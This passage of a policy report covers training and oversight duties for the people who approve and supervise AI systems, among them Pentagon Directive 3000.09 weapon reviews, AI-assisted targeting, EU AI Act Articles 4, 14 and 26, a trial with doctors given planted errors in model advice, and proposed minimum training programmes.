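Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting at equipment, such as incoming drones. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, so it requires no approval for an AI agent that attacks computer networks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. Since then, Congress has required the department to report any waiver.

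Few outsiders can judge how well the review works. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the Pentagon said in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet needed a review. In August 2023 an official said that the department had started using the process but could not discuss it.

The directive sets unusually specific training duties. Each military service must certify that operators understand the weapon's capabilities and can use it lawfully. It must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. But the directive requires no training for the three officials who approve the weapon. A working group of lawyers, testers and other specialists supports them, much as an advisory group supports OpenAI's chief executive.

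The 2023 text may already be out of date. NSPM-11 gave the department until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still treated the 2023 directive as current. The law requires the secretary to report any change to Congress within 30 days, so Congress should know whether the directive has changed. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in June that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked how the department would make up for any cut in testing time or loss of human judgement.

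### Approving a weapon and authorising its use

Approval for fielding doesn't authorise any particular attack. Suppose the three officials approve a drone for destroying armoured vehicles in open desert. A commander who wants to use it near a village still has to decide whether civilians are present, whether the law of war and the rules of engagement permit the attack, and whether anyone has tested the drone in such a place. The strike can't be undone, even if the department later withdraws the drone.

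These jobs call for different practice. The officials have time to ask for evidence, so they need to practise on cases where test results are unclear and a service is pressing them to approve. The commander may have only minutes, and needs to practise refusing or aborting an attack at realistic speed.

A September 2026 memo from Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, speeds up the approval of counter-drone systems but does not change the rules on using them in operations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials should complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information, weigh the risk of delay, and sign an explanation for every refusal. Requiring explanations could expose weak objections, but if officials need not explain approvals as fully, refusing becomes harder than approving. Robert Lund faced the same shift in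 the burden of proof before the Challenger launch. The memo also counts a system as a success only if operators have the training and permission to use it lawfully and safely. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

AI increasingly influences the second decision too. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had shortened some decisions from hours to minutes, and that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. If an operator receives 60 recommendations an hour and needs four minutes to check one properly, they can check only 15. Training cannot solve this, so the commander has to slow the system down, add people, or accept that most recommendations will not be checked properly.

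The pressure may grow. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them, although a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that Directive 3000.09 should explicitly cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons. This seems right, since officials could otherwise examine a drone but miss the software that chooses its targets.

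More training also needs people to provide it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office that helps manage education on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts. It also describes a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects, conducted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. This is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. NSPM-11 also ordered a new AI curriculum for national security staff by early October, which will need teachers.

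### Hospitals, companies and public bodies in the EU

A hospital that buys an AI system usually can't change it, but its staff can refuse the system's advice, stop using it and report faults. Three articles of the EU AI Act cover these abilities.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organisations that provide or use AI systems | Take steps to give staff enough AI literacy for their work | Since 2 February 2025, in its original wording |
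| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a serious risk. | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

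High-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply first to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, emergency triage and decisions on public benefits, and later to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

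Article 4 of the EU AI Act never prescribed a course or an examination. In its November 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission sought to replace companies' duty on AI literacy with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage it. The proposal kept the separate duty to train people who oversee high-risk systems. Organisations should check the amended text before relying on the original wording of Article 4.

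The overseer's authority may be the most important requirement in Article 26. A nurse who can recognise a bad triage score but needs a manager's permission to ignore it cannot oversee the system at night when no manager is available. A hospital could test this by asking the night staff who may override the system, then checking how long an override takes. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

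### A 20-hour course for doctors

Training in AI literacy doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write requests to them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o.

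The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for doctors who received the unaltered advice. The errors lowered scores even though the doctors had recently studied how to check a model's answers and were free to ignore the advice.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The doctors also worked on written cases under a time limit, with a model that is now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that could make doctors less watchful for the rest. Still, the trial is a good reason not to count attendance at a course as success. An employer should plant errors in practice cases and see whether staff catch them. Someone who usually misses one error in five has about a 90% chance of missing at least one of ten planted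 errors.

### Organisations without a dedicated team

A clinic with twelve staff cannot set up a safety board, but it can name one person to oversee its AI system and another to stand in. If each spent half a day every quarter practising finding errors planted in test cases and working without the system, that would take four working days a year in total. Several clinics could share the person who writes the test cases. The clinic could also make its decisions easier to reverse by using AI only where a staff member checks the result before it affects a patient.

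A small AI developer has a harder problem if it wants to publish its model's weights. Most small developers' models are far less capable than the leading ones, so they need only modest checks. If a model might give dangerous help and the developer can't afford the testing to find out, it should host the model and limit its use, or leave it unpublished until an outside group has tested it. A developer that retrains somebody else's open model can't rely on the original tests, because retraining can remove safeguards or add abilities.

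### Minimum programmes

In the table below, "Duty" marks a requirement of the EU AI Act or of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy. All other entries are proposals based on the evidence in earlier sections. Article 4 of the Act may also require general AI literacy in all the civilian settings, depending on its amended wording.

| Setting | Who trains | On what | How often | How to test success |
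|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Executives who approve releases, their stand-ins and on-call staff | Length of stages, unclear alerts and withdrawal | Forecasts monthly, a withdrawal drill quarterly, a release rehearsal yearly | Time to recognise a planted problem, and time to withdraw the model |
| Open-weight release | Executives, directors and the engineers who upload the weights | Worst-case tests, inconclusive results and stopping an upload | Before each release of a more capable model | They find errors planted in a safety case, and stop a dummy upload before a full copy is public |
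| Armed forces | **Duty:** operators and commanders. Proposal: the three approving officials. | **Duty:** the weapon's abilities and limits, and lawful use. Proposal: unclear test results, for the officials. | **Duty:** periodic review of the training, with no fixed interval. Proposal: practice yearly and after any major change. | **Duty:** the service certifies its operators. Proposal: they reject false recommendations at realistic speed. |
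| Hospital, company or public body in the EU | **Duty from December 2027 or August 2028:** people who oversee high-risk systems. Proposal: the managers who buy them. | **Duty from the same dates:** whatever competent oversight of the system requires. Proposal: bad advice, overrides and working without the system. | At the start, then quarterly and after a major update | They catch ten planted errors, and can override the system without asking anyone |
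| Small organisation | One named person and a stand-in. **The same duties apply if it uses a high-risk system in the EU.** | The system's known faults, and how to stop using it | Half a day each quarter | An outsider's planted errors, and one unannounced switch to working without the system each year |
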